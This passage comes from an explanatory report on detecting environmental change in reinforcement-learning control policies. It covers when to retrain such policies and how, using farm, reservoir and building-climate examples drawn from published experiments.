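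The delays are measured in observations, so a farm that applied the rule with h = 4 to its annual harvests would need about eight years to detect a lasting drop of one standard deviation.

### Tests on a lunar lander and a balancing pole

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a fixed policy for LunarLander, a game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights, then tested it on 20 flights for each of nine faults. In each 500-step test recording, the fault was present for the last 334 steps.

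They scored the detectors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector rates a step with the fault as more suspicious than a step without it from the same part of the flight. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the detector with the highest score for each of six faults. "False alarms" is the share of normal steps that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95 per cent of the faulty ones. The delay uses each detector's own, usually stricter, threshold.

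| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Statistics of recent readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Engine repeats an old command | Rarity of the readings | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movements larger | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements grow gradually | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
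| Movements larger only when the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The dynamics model had the best average score of the eight detectors, but its alarms came very late. Its threshold was the largest error in a held-out set of normal data, so a fault had to produce a larger error to trigger an alarm. A detector based on statistics of recent readings had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught the larger movements after 27 steps, compared with 297 for the dynamics model.

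A clogged valve is most like the last fault in the table, because it matters only when the controller irrigates. No detector reliably recognised that engine fault, partly because the scoring counts every step after the onset as faulty, even when the main engine is off. CUSUM gave the earliest alarms for it, after 146 steps on average, but its AUROC was 0.47, so those alarms probably had little to do with the fault.

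Small changes were much harder to detect than large ones. When the researchers made all movements 15 per cent larger, the dynamics model scored 0.61, and catching 95 per cent of faulty steps would have meant false alarms on 70 per cent of normal ones. With movements 120 per cent larger, it scored 0.93 and the false-alarm rate fell to 17 per cent.

One detector, which measures how quickly similar flights drift apart, also distinguished late steps from early ones in normal flights, with an AUROC of 0.81, apparently because its score rises during any flight. A farm monitor could similarly mistake normal seasonal variation for a problem if it compared July with April, so it should compare each reading with the same stage of earlier seasons.

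Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, tried a much simpler detector. For each reading it uses only the average of the last ten values and a measure of how closely the latest value resembles the others. Training took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for a dynamics model of the kind that did best on LunarLander. One of their tests was Cartpole, where the policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They added noise that persisted from step to step and set its strength by how much reward it cost. These are the AUROC scores for noise in the observations that depends on one previous step:

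| Noise | Reward lost | DEEDEE | Dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1% | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 25% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Strong | 50% | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The dynamics model did little better than chance here. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, it scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on the same kind of noise, but about 0.50 when the noise depended on the two previous steps instead of one. A detector's ranking in one environment is therefore a poor guide to its ranking in another, so an owner would have to test several detectors on the faults that seem likely.

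### What an alarm leaves open

DEEDEE's scores in Cartpole were almost the same for noise that reduced the reward by 1 per cent and noise that reduced it by 50 per cent. An owner who retrained at every alarm would therefore retrain about as readily for a trivial loss as for a serious one. Unusual readings are evidence that the policy is in conditions it wasn't trained on, but it may still act well in them. For example, the best action in a record-breaking heatwave may be the same as on an ordinary hot day, and a policy that still chose it would lose no reward.

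Reward can fall even when no better policy exists. In a drought, for example, much of the loss may be unavoidable. Reward can also rise while the policy becomes outdated, as it did when the simulated office policy moved from Arizona to Washington State. A monitor that looks for drops in reward would have missed that change, although a retrained policy would have earned more.

One remedy is to compare the policy with a simpler method under the same weather. A farm could manage one strip of the field by a fixed schedule and monitor the difference in income between that strip and the rest. A drought lowers both, so much of its effect cancels out. If the policy used to earn 20 more per hectare than the schedule and now earns 40 less, at least 40 of the loss is recoverable, because the farm could switch to the schedule. More may be recoverable, since a retrained policy might do better than both.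 The comparison needs several seasons or strips, because differences in soil could produce the same result.

If the farm has a trustworthy simulator, it can learn more by replaying the recent season with both the fixed policy and a retrained one. The developers should train on one set of seasons and test on another to avoid the hindsight that inflated the Iowa results. This test takes computing time but does not require deploying the new policy. It may show that the alarm was correct but that retraining would not help.

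### Retraining on a schedule or on a trigger

The simplest plan is to retrain at fixed intervals, whatever the monitors show. *Continuous re-optimization of reservoir policies as an adaptation to climate change* (2022) tested this on reservoirs in California's Sacramento and San Joaquin river basin. The researchers re-optimised the release rules at intervals of 1 to 20 years, using the most recent 5 to 50 years of observations, to find the best balance between adapting quickly and adapting correctly. In simulations driven by climate projections, the updated rules supplied water more reliably than the historical ones.

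Estimating how often very dry summers occur involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy. If they come one year in twenty, a five-year window has a 23 per cent chance of containing at least one. A policy optimised on a window that does would treat such summers as at least four times more common than they are. A 50-year window makes this mistake less likely but reacts slowly. Ten years after the rate has risen to one in five, the window will contain four very dry summers on average, which gives an estimated rate of 8 per cent instead of 20.

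A fixed schedule can also bring an update too late, or when none is needed. Sunkara, Herman and Giuliani (2026), in *Adaptation Triggers and Indicator Interpretability for Dynamic Reoptimization of Reservoir Control Policies*, a later study from the same research group, therefore used a trigger at Oroville Reservoir. Their system has two levels:

- An inner policy decides how much water to release from the current storage, the day of the year and a five-day forecast of inflow.
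- An outer rule monitors long-term statistics of climate and water demand, along with the reservoir's recent performance. When these indicators cross certain thresholds, the system re-optimises the inner policy.

The researchers optimised both levels together on one set of climate projections and tested the resulting policies on another. The adaptive policies matched or beat the historical benchmark on every objective and also performed well in projections outside the training set.

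Water demand, flood cost and mean annual flow, measured over different periods, had the most influence on when the system re-optimised. A long-run average of flow responds mainly to lasting change, since one year with half the usual flow lowers a 30-year mean by less than 2 per cent. Demand can grow without any change in the weather, so a reservoir may need new rules even after a decade of ordinary rain.

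Beating the historical benchmark does not show that a trigger works better than a schedule, because both plans update the rules. The thresholds are also a kind of fixed policy, which suited the simulated climates but could trigger too early or too late in a climate unlike any of the projections. In their review of such planning, *Climate adaptation as a control problem*, Herman, Quinn and colleagues (2020) concluded that uncertainty about the climate and human systems prevents planners from identifying an optimal way to adapt. They list the choice of indicators to monitor as an open research problem.

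Controllers for buildings collect data much faster than those for reservoirs. *Deep learning methods applied to modeling and policy optimization in large buildings* (Naug, 2022) describes a controller that retrains when its reward declines, and tests it in simulation and in a university building. *An End-to-End Relearning Framework for Building Energy Optimization* (Naug, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) describes the trigger in detail. The program fits a trend line to the rewards of the last two to six hours. It starts retraining if the line slopes downwards, accounts for more than 65 per cent of the variation, and has a p-value below 0.05. The controller then trains in models of the building that have been updated with the latest data.

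They simulated a five-zone building for a year with weather from Nashville, Tennessee. The program detected 24 changes in the weather, 14 in the temperature settings, 11 increases in the heat load and 26 combinations of these. In the week after a detected change, the controller used less energy than methods that updated on a schedule, such as a PPO policy with updates every 12 hours and a planner with a new model every week. It kept temperatures about as close to their targets as the planner did. Retraining took 60 to 80 per cent less time than for the two methods that learned directly from the building, because the controller could train in many simulations at once.

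These other controllers also used different algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the trigger. A fairer test would be to retrain the same controller once a week and measure energy use over the whole year, including the weeks without an alarm.

The trigger may also have been too sensitive. Naug and colleagues report 8 to 16 retraining phases a week, which would be more than 400 a year, but only 75 detected changes. If both figures are right, most retraining did not follow any of these changes. Energy use can rise for hours on a hot day, which alone might make the reward trend downward. The researchers suggest that the controller retained too little of what it had learned. A controller that forgets how to handle mild weather will lose reward when mild weather returns, and that loss will trigger the next retraining.

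*Towards optimal HVAC control in non-stationary building environments combining active change detection* (Deng, Zhang and Qi, 2022) describes a controller that looks for changes in the building's environment instead of relying on a decline in performance. It learns a suitable strategy for each environment it identifies. In simulations, it used up to 13 per cent less energy than a standard deep Q-network and improved comfort by up to 9 per cent. These are the largest improvements, so a typical building would probably gain less. The method depends on identifying the changes correctly. In Liu's experiments with other environments, the size of the detection window affected the reward, which stabilised only once the window was large enough.

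### Whether retraining pays

None of these triggers accounts for the cost of retraining, which includes data collection, experts' time, computing and the risk of deploying a new model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, point out that methods which retrain on every detected shift retrain far too often when retraining is expensive. Their method forecasts how well the current model and a retrained one would perform in future periods, then decides whether to retrain based on the costs and the uncertainty of the forecasts. It did better than existing methods on seven datasets, all for classification tasks such as recognising fraud rather than control problems.

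Regol and colleagues also derived a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Let T be the number of periods ahead and α the cost of retraining, measured so that 1 is the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. Let L be the largest difference in error rate between two models trained one period apart. The best plan then retrains at most

T − √(α/L)

times. Suppose T is 12 months, α is 0.5 and L is 0.004. The limit is 0.8, so the owner should never retrain during the year. A direct calculation explains why. A model retrained in month 6 has an error rate at most 6 × 0.004 lower than the original's, and it has seven months in which to use this advantage. The total gain is at most 0.168, well below the cost of 0.5, and no other month offers more.

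The limit is useful when conditions change gradually. An abrupt change can make L large, because a model trained just after the change may be far better than one trained just before it. If L rises to 0.2, the formula allows up to ten retrainings, so it gives the owner little guidance.

For a farm, the decision depends on how often the new conditions will occur. Let p be the share of future seasons they affect, G the loss that a retrained policy would recover in such a season, and C the amount it would lose in an ordinary one. Let K be the cost of retraining and H the number of seasons before the farm would retrain again anyway. Retraining pays if

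pG > (1 − p)C + K/H.

Suppose a policy retrained on drought earns 170 more per hectare in a drought, as in the driest Iowa simulation, and 17.5 less in any other season. Before the cost of retraining, the yearly averages are:

| Droughts | Gain in droughts | Loss in other seasons | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 season in 20 | 8.5 | 16.6 | −8.1 |
| 1 season in 5 | 34.0 | 14.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 season in 2 | 85.0 | 8.8 | 76.3 |

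The same policy is a mistake if droughts are as rare as before, but very profitable if they come every second season. The gain and the loss are equal when p, the share of seasons with drought, is 9.3 per cent, or about one season in 11. If retraining and testing cost 20 per hectare and the new policy lasts five seasons, K/H is 4, and the break-even share rises to 11.5 per cent.

One drought is weak evidence of how often droughts will come. After one very dry summer, the farmer in the first section saw a 31 per cent chance that the rate had risen from one summer in twenty to one in five, which gives an expected share of dry summers of 9.6 per cent. Retraining would then gain about 0.5 per hectare a year, much less than its cost of 4, so it would probably waste money. After two very dry summers in a row, the expected share is 14.6 per cent and the gain is about 10, so retraining is worth its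 cost. Waiting for the second summer costs the farmer almost nothing on average.

The estimate of G matters as much as the estimate of p. The figure of 170 for G includes the benefit of hindsight, and in the later Iowa experiments random weather reduced the advantage of drought training to about a third. If G is a third of 170, droughts would have to occur in about 24 per cent of seasons for retraining to be worthwhile, even if it were free. The farmer should therefore keep the old policy even if it were certain that droughts now come one year in five (20 per cent).

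Reducing C can change the decision just as much. If the retrained policy lost nothing in ordinary seasons, a gain of 170 in one season in twenty would average 8.5 a year. That is about twice the yearly cost of retraining, so retraining would be worthwhile for the farmer even without evidence that the climate had changed.

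## Trials of retraining methods

A farmer who decides to retrain a policy still has to choose what to train it on, whether to start from the old parameters, and how to preserve its performance in ordinary seasons. These choices affect how much the new policy improves in droughts and how much performance it loses in the years between them.

### One drought, one short record

A maize farm gets about 180 days of readings and one harvest from a drought, while the Iowa policies trained for 6,000 simulated seasons. *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought* (2026) explains that learned forecasts of corn yields perform poorly in drought years because the data contain very few of those years and their weather falls outside the range of earlier observations. A policy trained on the same records would have the same problem.

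Developers can instead use the short record to correct a simulator and then train the policy there. *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (2026) describes such a method for a controller that injects carbon dioxide underground. After an abnormal event such as a leak, the method freezes the old model of the reservoir and trains a small add-on to correct its predictions. The controller starts from its old parameters and trains partly on the few new records and partly in the corrected model. The add-on needs less data than a new model would because it learns only what has changed.

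A single event rarely shows which correction to a simulator is right. Suppose a simulator predicted 4,000 kg of maize and the farm harvested 3,000. Assuming either shallower roots or heat damage to the flowers would make the simulator match the harvest, but frequent light irrigation would help a crop with shallow roots and might do little for one with damaged flowers.

Training on generated variants of the drought, with rain on other days or more severe heat, stops the network from memorising one sequence of weather. This method still relies on the next drought resembling the last one.

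Mixing the new record with older data protects against both problems, but the proportions matter, as they do in domain randomisation. One drought among 40 seasons may hardly change the policy, while an even mix would prepare it too much for drought. A developer can set how often droughts appear in training separately from how much each season counts. After one very dry summer, the farmer in the earlier example expected such summers in 9.6 per cent of years. Training could draw droughts half the time and multiply their weight by 0.096/0.5, or about 0.19, and that of ordinary seasons by 1.81.

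Old data can also make learning more stable. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) tested a substitute for the simulator's data when they are no longer available. The old policy first runs unchanged for a few trials, and the data it collects fill the store that training draws from. This stabilized learning on a four-legged robot and a race car, but a robot arm learned well without it.

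The planned controller for the Danish sea gates relearns in simulation with each new weather forecast and does not need a long record. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, each strategy covers at most three days, the period for which the forecast is valid, so the controller does not have to retain what it learned for the previous one. This approach would not work for a maize farm, where nitrogen applied in June affects a harvest months later.

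### Simulators that are wrong about extremes

Retraining in a simulator helps only if the simulator responds to extreme weather roughly as the real system does. For crops, the evidence depends on the kind of extreme:

- **Drought:** *Excessive rainfall leads to maize yield loss* compared 12 crop models with US harvests. The middle prediction of the 12 reproduced the losses from drought well.
- **Heat:** *Consistent negative response of US crops to high temperatures* found that nine models together matched the average observed effect of days above 30 °C. Each such day cuts the yield of rain-fed maize by up to 6 per cent.
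- **Excessive rain:** Most of the 12 models missed the damage. A version of DSSAT, the simulator in the Iowa studies, was one of the few that showed any loss, but the loss was much too small.

A crop model can be wrong about a particular field even when the average over many models and regions is good. *A framework for model-assisted T x E x M exploration in maize* (2022) found that its simulator overestimated yields at several warm southern sites. This is probably partly because the simulator does not include any direct effect of heat on flowering, pollination and grain-filling, although southern farmers may also grow different varieties. *State-of-the-art global models underestimate impacts from climate extremes* tested another 12 crop models against the European heat and drought of 2003, when the European Union's maize production fell by 21 per cent. Its general conclusion is that such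 models underestimate the effects of extremes.

This kind of error does harm when it changes which action looks best. At the Iowa study's 1999 prices, 10 kg of nitrogen costs $3.90. If the simulator predicts that it will add 80 kg of maize, worth $5.67, the retrained policy will apply it. If heat has damaged the flowers and the real gain is only 40 kg, worth $2.83, the farm loses about $1 on each dose. A simulator that overstated every harvest by the same 500 kg would do no harm, because the best dose would stay the same.

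The farmer can test for this before retraining by running the simulator with the drought's weather and the fertiliser actually applied, then comparing the simulated harvest with the real one. A match on one harvest is weak evidence, so the test is worth repeating on earlier years of extreme weather.

### Old parameters or a fresh start

Retraining can start from the old policy's parameters (a warm start, or fine-tuning) or from random ones (a fresh start). According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a warm start is necessary when data are scarce. When a simulator can supply millions of steps, a fresh start is also possible and sometimes works better.

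In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) tested how training on one task affects learning the next, using a simulated robot arm. Two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO, almost always learned to push an object around a wall within 3 million steps when they started from random parameters. When they started from networks already trained to sweep an object into a hole, both failed completely at the wall task. This harm from earlier training is called negative transfer.

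Ahn and colleagues then ran 780 experiments on pairs of tasks, using only tasks that the algorithms could learn from scratch. Negative transfer was common and generally worse for PPO than for SAC, but it varied greatly with which tasks were paired and which came first. With SAC, tasks that involved sliding a plate rarely caused negative transfer or were affected by it. They therefore reset the learning network for every new task, then train a second network to imitate both the new policy and the earlier ones.

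Whether a warm start beats a fresh one seems to depend mostly on how similar the tasks are. *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) reports "forward transfer", the share of the possible improvement over a fresh start that a method achieves during training. If a new network averages 40 per cent success while it learns and a warm-started one averages 70, forward transfer is 30/60, or 0.5. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.69 both on a series of variations of the game Space Invaders and on variations of Freeway. On a series of different robot-arm tasks it scored −0.21, so a fresh start was better. A drier season on the same farm is probably more like a variation of one game than a new task for a robot arm, which favours a warm start.

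The developer can also use a short trial to choose which policy to start training from. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, briefly run three candidates in the new environment: the latest policy, a policy that combines the skills from all earlier tasks, and a random one. They then train from whichever earns the most reward. This guards against starting from a learned policy that performs worse than a random one. The trial may not detect a policy that performs tolerably at first but then learns slowly, so where simulation takes little compute, it is safer to train from both a learned policy and a random one and compare the results.

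### An evolutionary method for large shifts

Paul and Deshmukh (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest*, designed a retraining method for shifts too large for robust training, such as a warehouse with newly blocked aisles. Their method, Evolutionary Robust Policy Optimization (ERPO), starts a new policy from scratch but uses the old one as a guide. After each batch of runs, it changes the probability π(s, a) of taking action a in state s:

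π_next(s, a) = π(s, a) · f(s, a) / Σ π(s, a′) f(s, a′),

where f(s, a) is the average return of the runs that took action a in state s, and the sum covers all the actions a′ available there. Biologists use the same equation to describe how a type of animal that leaves more offspring than average spreads through a population.

Suppose a robot turns left or right at a junction with equal probability. Runs that turned left earned 300 on average and runs that turned right earned 100, so the overall average is 200. The rule multiplies the probability of turning left by 300/200, which raises it from 50 to 75 per cent. If the returns stay the same, it reaches 90 per cent after the second batch and 96 per cent after the third. The speed depends on the reward values the designers choose. If 1,000 were added to every return, left would still be better by 200, but the first update would raise its probability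 only to 54 per cent.

Under this rule, an action with a probability of zero can never come back, and the old policy may have ruled out the very action that the new conditions require. ERPO therefore gives every action the same probability in the new policy at the start, and collects its data with a mixture of the two policies:

π_train = w · π_old + (1 − w) · π_new.

The weight w falls after each batch until it reaches a small minimum. In these tasks, nearly all the reward comes at the goal, which a random policy seldom reaches in a large grid. Early on, the old policy brings the agent to the goal often enough for the new policy to learn. In the published algorithm, the final policy is still a mixture of the two, so it occasionally makes the old policy's choices, which could be dangerous if one now leads into a hole.

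Paul and Deshmukh prove that each update improves the policy until it is optimal if the reward comes almost entirely at the goal, the batches are large, and every batch visits every state. A maize farm roughly meets the first condition, since most of its income comes at harvest, but it can't meet the last, because soil moisture varies continuously.

They tested ERPO on five grid tasks, each with three levels of difficulty:

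| Task | What changed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | More holes in the ice | 500 minus the steps taken, at the goal |
| CliffWalking | More cliff, which sends the agent back to the start | −1 per step, +500 at the goal |
| Taxi | Dividers that force detours | −1 per step, +2,500 for a delivery |
| DistributionShift | More lava, which ends the episode | 2,000 minus the steps taken, at the goal |
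| Walls & Lava | Walls, lava or both in an empty grid | 2,000 minus the steps taken, at the goal |

The environment changes moved between 15 and 40 per cent of the next-state probability. For shifts this large, the worst-case bounds on loss guarantee almost nothing. The methods used for comparison were PPO, DQN and A2C, each trained both from scratch and from a warm start, and PPO with domain randomisation.

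ERPO usually needed the fewest steps to reach a good policy. In Walls & Lava, its closest rivals among the fresh starts and domain randomisation needed up to ten times as many steps. Most of the other algorithms never settled on a good policy in CliffWalking, although A2C with a warm start beat ERPO at the easiest level. Warm starts did slightly better than fresh ones overall. In a preliminary test on a 100 by 100 grid with 20 per cent new obstacles, ERPO's paths averaged 116.05 steps, compared with 122.43 for PPO, 118.00 for Q-learning and 118.41 for A*, a standard route-finding algorithm.

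ERPO's path was 5 per cent shorter than PPO's but less than 2 per cent shorter than that of Q-learning, a much older method. Some of ERPO's advantage over the neural networks may come from keeping a separate entry for every state, which suits small grids. This lets it change its action at one junction without affecting any other, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all states.

### Why new training erases old skill

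Sharing parameters causes catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a policy sets the season's nitrogen at b + c × rain, where rain is 1 in an ordinary year and 0.2 in a drought. The best amounts are 180 kg in an ordinary year and 100 kg in a drought. The policy has trained only on ordinary years and learned b = 0 and c = 180, so it applies only 36 kg in a drought.

Training on the drought alone raises b and c until the drought dose is right, at about b = 62 and c = 192. The policy then applies 254 kg in an ordinary year, 74 kg too much. The values b = 80 and c = 100 would be right in both kinds of year, but any other pair that gives 100 kg in a drought fits the drought data equally well.

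Forgetting can also harm performance in the new conditions, as Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. One of their robots had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt and push an object around a wall, in that order. Before fine-tuning, it could already do the last two steps. While learning the first two, it rarely reached the last two and forgot how to do them, so it did no better than a robot trained from scratch. When training also penalised departures from the old policy's actions in the last two steps, the robot completed the whole sequence 80 per cent of the time.

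The same happened in NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. A network trained to copy another program scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Plain fine-tuning made it worse, while fine-tuning with protection against forgetting raised its score to over 10,000. A reservoir policy could fail similarly. If it keeps emptying the reservoir by June early in retraining on a drought, it may forget how to manage August before it learns to make the water last that long.

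### Replay, penalties and separate storage

In the nitrogen example, replaying ordinary years while training on droughts gives b = 80 and c = 100. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) names memory and privacy as the main limits of replay. Some methods train a second network to imitate past experience instead of storing it, but errors in the imitations can build up. A farm with a simulator has neither problem, because it can produce ordinary seasons as needed.

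The stored data need not be large. Sun and colleagues keep the states and actions from only the last 1 or 2 per cent of training on each task, and use them to build the combined policy. The choice of states in which the new policy learns from the old one matters more. In NetHack, the best results came from penalising the new policy for differing from the old one in the states that the new policy visited. On the robot sequence, this failed because the old policy's actions were not useful in the first two steps. For a drought, the developer should likewise train the new policy to imitate the old one only in ordinary seasons.

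Parameter penalties such as elastic weight consolidation need no old data, but restrict what the network can learn. In the nitrogen example, b and c matter equally in ordinary years, so the penalty resists changes in both equally. It does so even when b rises and c falls by the same amount, which would leave the ordinary dose unchanged. A penalty strong enough to halve the changes gives 217 kg in an ordinary year and 68 kg in a drought, both wrong. Wołczyk and colleagues found this method consistently weaker than the other protections they tested, although in the Iowa trial it led to less forgetting than replay with a small memory.

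Separate storage avoids the conflict by keeping different parameters for different conditions. Hu and colleagues' method, CKA-RL, stores one set of base parameters and, for each later task, a list of the changes made to them. The parameters for task k are

θ_k = θ_base + Σ αⱼvⱼ + v_k,

where each vⱼ is the list of changes from an earlier task, the weights αⱼ add up to 1, and v_k starts at zero. Training adjusts only the weights and v_k. A farm with stored changes for a drought and for a heatwave could begin a hot drought with a blend of the two. When the store is full, the program averages the two most similar lists.

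They tested CKA-RL on the two games and the series of robot-arm tasks, with a million steps of training per task. These are averages over the three series:

| Method | Average success | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| New network for each task | 0.392 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, only the last network kept | 0.208 | 0.389 |
| Fine-tuning, a copy saved after each task | 0.703 | 0.389 |
| CompoNet, the best earlier method | 0.720 | 0.467 |
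| CKA-RL | 0.750 | 0.505 |

CKA-RL's published gains of 4.20 per cent in overall performance and 8.02 per cent in forward transfer are relative to CompoNet. In absolute terms, average success rose by 3 points, which is small compared with the reported spread of about 30 points. On the robot-arm tasks, CKA-RL's forward transfer was −0.003, so the stored changes gave no advantage over training from scratch.

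Saving a copy of the network after each task raised average success by 50 points without any change to the training. CKA-RL added 5 more, but it still forgets earlier tasks. On Freeway, its success on those tasks fell by 0.45 after later training, and its final parameters alone averaged 0.397 over all tasks, compared with 0.373 for plain fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues argue that storing a separate model for every task does not scale, which is a serious problem for a robot with hundreds of tasks. A farmer who needs one policy for ordinary years and one for droughts can easily store both, but must be able to tell early enough which kind of year it is.

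### Networks that stop learning

A network that has trained for a long time can lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes training a simulated ant-like robot to walk while changing the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO learned well before the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode.

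Part of the explanation is that most units in the ant's network went dormant. Many of the network's units output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. If a unit's weights drift until that sum is negative for every observation, the unit becomes dormant, always outputting zero. A small change in its weights then has no effect, so training stops adjusting them. The network's weights also grew, and its remaining units became less diverse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that these symptoms do not always occur together.

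Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, it largely preserved the ant's ability to learn. In a separate test on images, they added new categories five at a time and compared a network that kept training with one that restarted each time. The network that kept training was better at first but fell behind after 40 categories, and was 5 per cent less accurate by the end. The advantage of a warm start can therefore wear off after many rounds of retraining.

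Resetting whole units can itself destabilise a policy, according to McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*. Their method moves each unit only part of the way back towards random weights:

new weight = (1 − r) × old weight + r × random weight.

The fraction r is largest for units that contribute less than average to learning. A unit 10 per cent above the average gets about a third of the maximum r, and one 30 per cent above gets less than 2 per cent. The researchers trained a similar ant for 400 million steps and changed the friction every 20 million. They counted a collapse when the return fell by at least 8,000 and stayed down for 4 million steps. Only partial resets avoided collapse in all 15 runs. Two methods that reset whole units also avoided collapse when the minimum fall was set at 10,000, but when it was set at 4,000, every rival method that reset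 whole units collapsed in more than 40 per cent of its runs.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated robot tasks and reset all the networks every 200,000 steps while keeping the stored experience. The resets helped on the two harder tasks, especially when the observations were noisier, but not on the easiest. In the hardest settings, the main failure was runaway growth in the network's predictions of future reward, rather than plasticity loss. Remedies for plasticity loss also failed to fix the negative transfer in Ahn and colleagues' experiments, so a network that learns slowly after a change may not have lost plasticity.

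Loss of plasticity is probably a modest danger for a farm policy. The Iowa policy that trained on six climates in sequence took about 3.8 million daily steps, roughly the point at which the ant trained with PPO began to fail, but it used a different algorithm and showed no such collapse. A farm that retrains every few years can also train a new policy from scratch each time. The danger matters more for a system such as Cursor Tab, which releases a new version every few hours. Lyft's weighted sum of factors can't lose plasticity through dormant units because it has no hidden units.

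### Checks before release

A new policy should face ordinary seasons, the extremes it trained on and extremes it has never met, alongside the old policy and a simple rule. The returns in this example are invented:

| Test seasons | Old policy | New policy | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 585 | 570 | 567 |
| Droughts used in training | 100 | 260 | 198 |
| Droughts held out | 110 | 170 | 200 |

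The third row shows that much of the new policy's gain came from familiarity with particular droughts, and that the schedule does better in unfamiliar ones. A developer who looked only at the first two rows would miss this and release the new policy. The farm would do best to keep the old policy for ordinary years and switch to the schedule in a drought.

The droughts used for testing have to be different events from those used for training. If the developers generate 100 variants of one drought and hold out 20 for testing, the policy has in effect already trained on the test drought. With four recorded droughts, they can train on three and test on the fourth, repeating this until each has been used as the test. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) applies a similar principle to computer networks, with separate held-out tests for each family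 of difficult conditions.

A trial should run all the policies through the same seasons, because it then needs fewer seasons to measure the differences between them. Suppose returns vary between seasons with a standard deviation of 100, but the difference between two policies in the same season has a standard deviation of only 30. Estimating the average difference with a standard error of 5 takes 36 shared seasons, or 800 separate ones for each policy. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) compares its controllers in pairs on held-out weather. It also states that training on more varied weather does not prevent losses in unseen conditions.

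Simulated tests can't reveal the simulator's own errors, so the new policy should next be tested on the real farm. At first, the old policy stays in control while the computer records what the new one would have done. This catches absurd decisions, such as applying 200 kg of nitrogen in a single day, but doesn't show how the crop would have responded. To find that out, the farmer can let the new policy manage one strip of the field for a season.

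The old policy should remain available after the new one is released, with an agreed trigger for returning to it, such as a shortfall against the comparison strip. Switching back is safest between seasons, because in July the new policy may have left the soil drier than any the old one was trained on.
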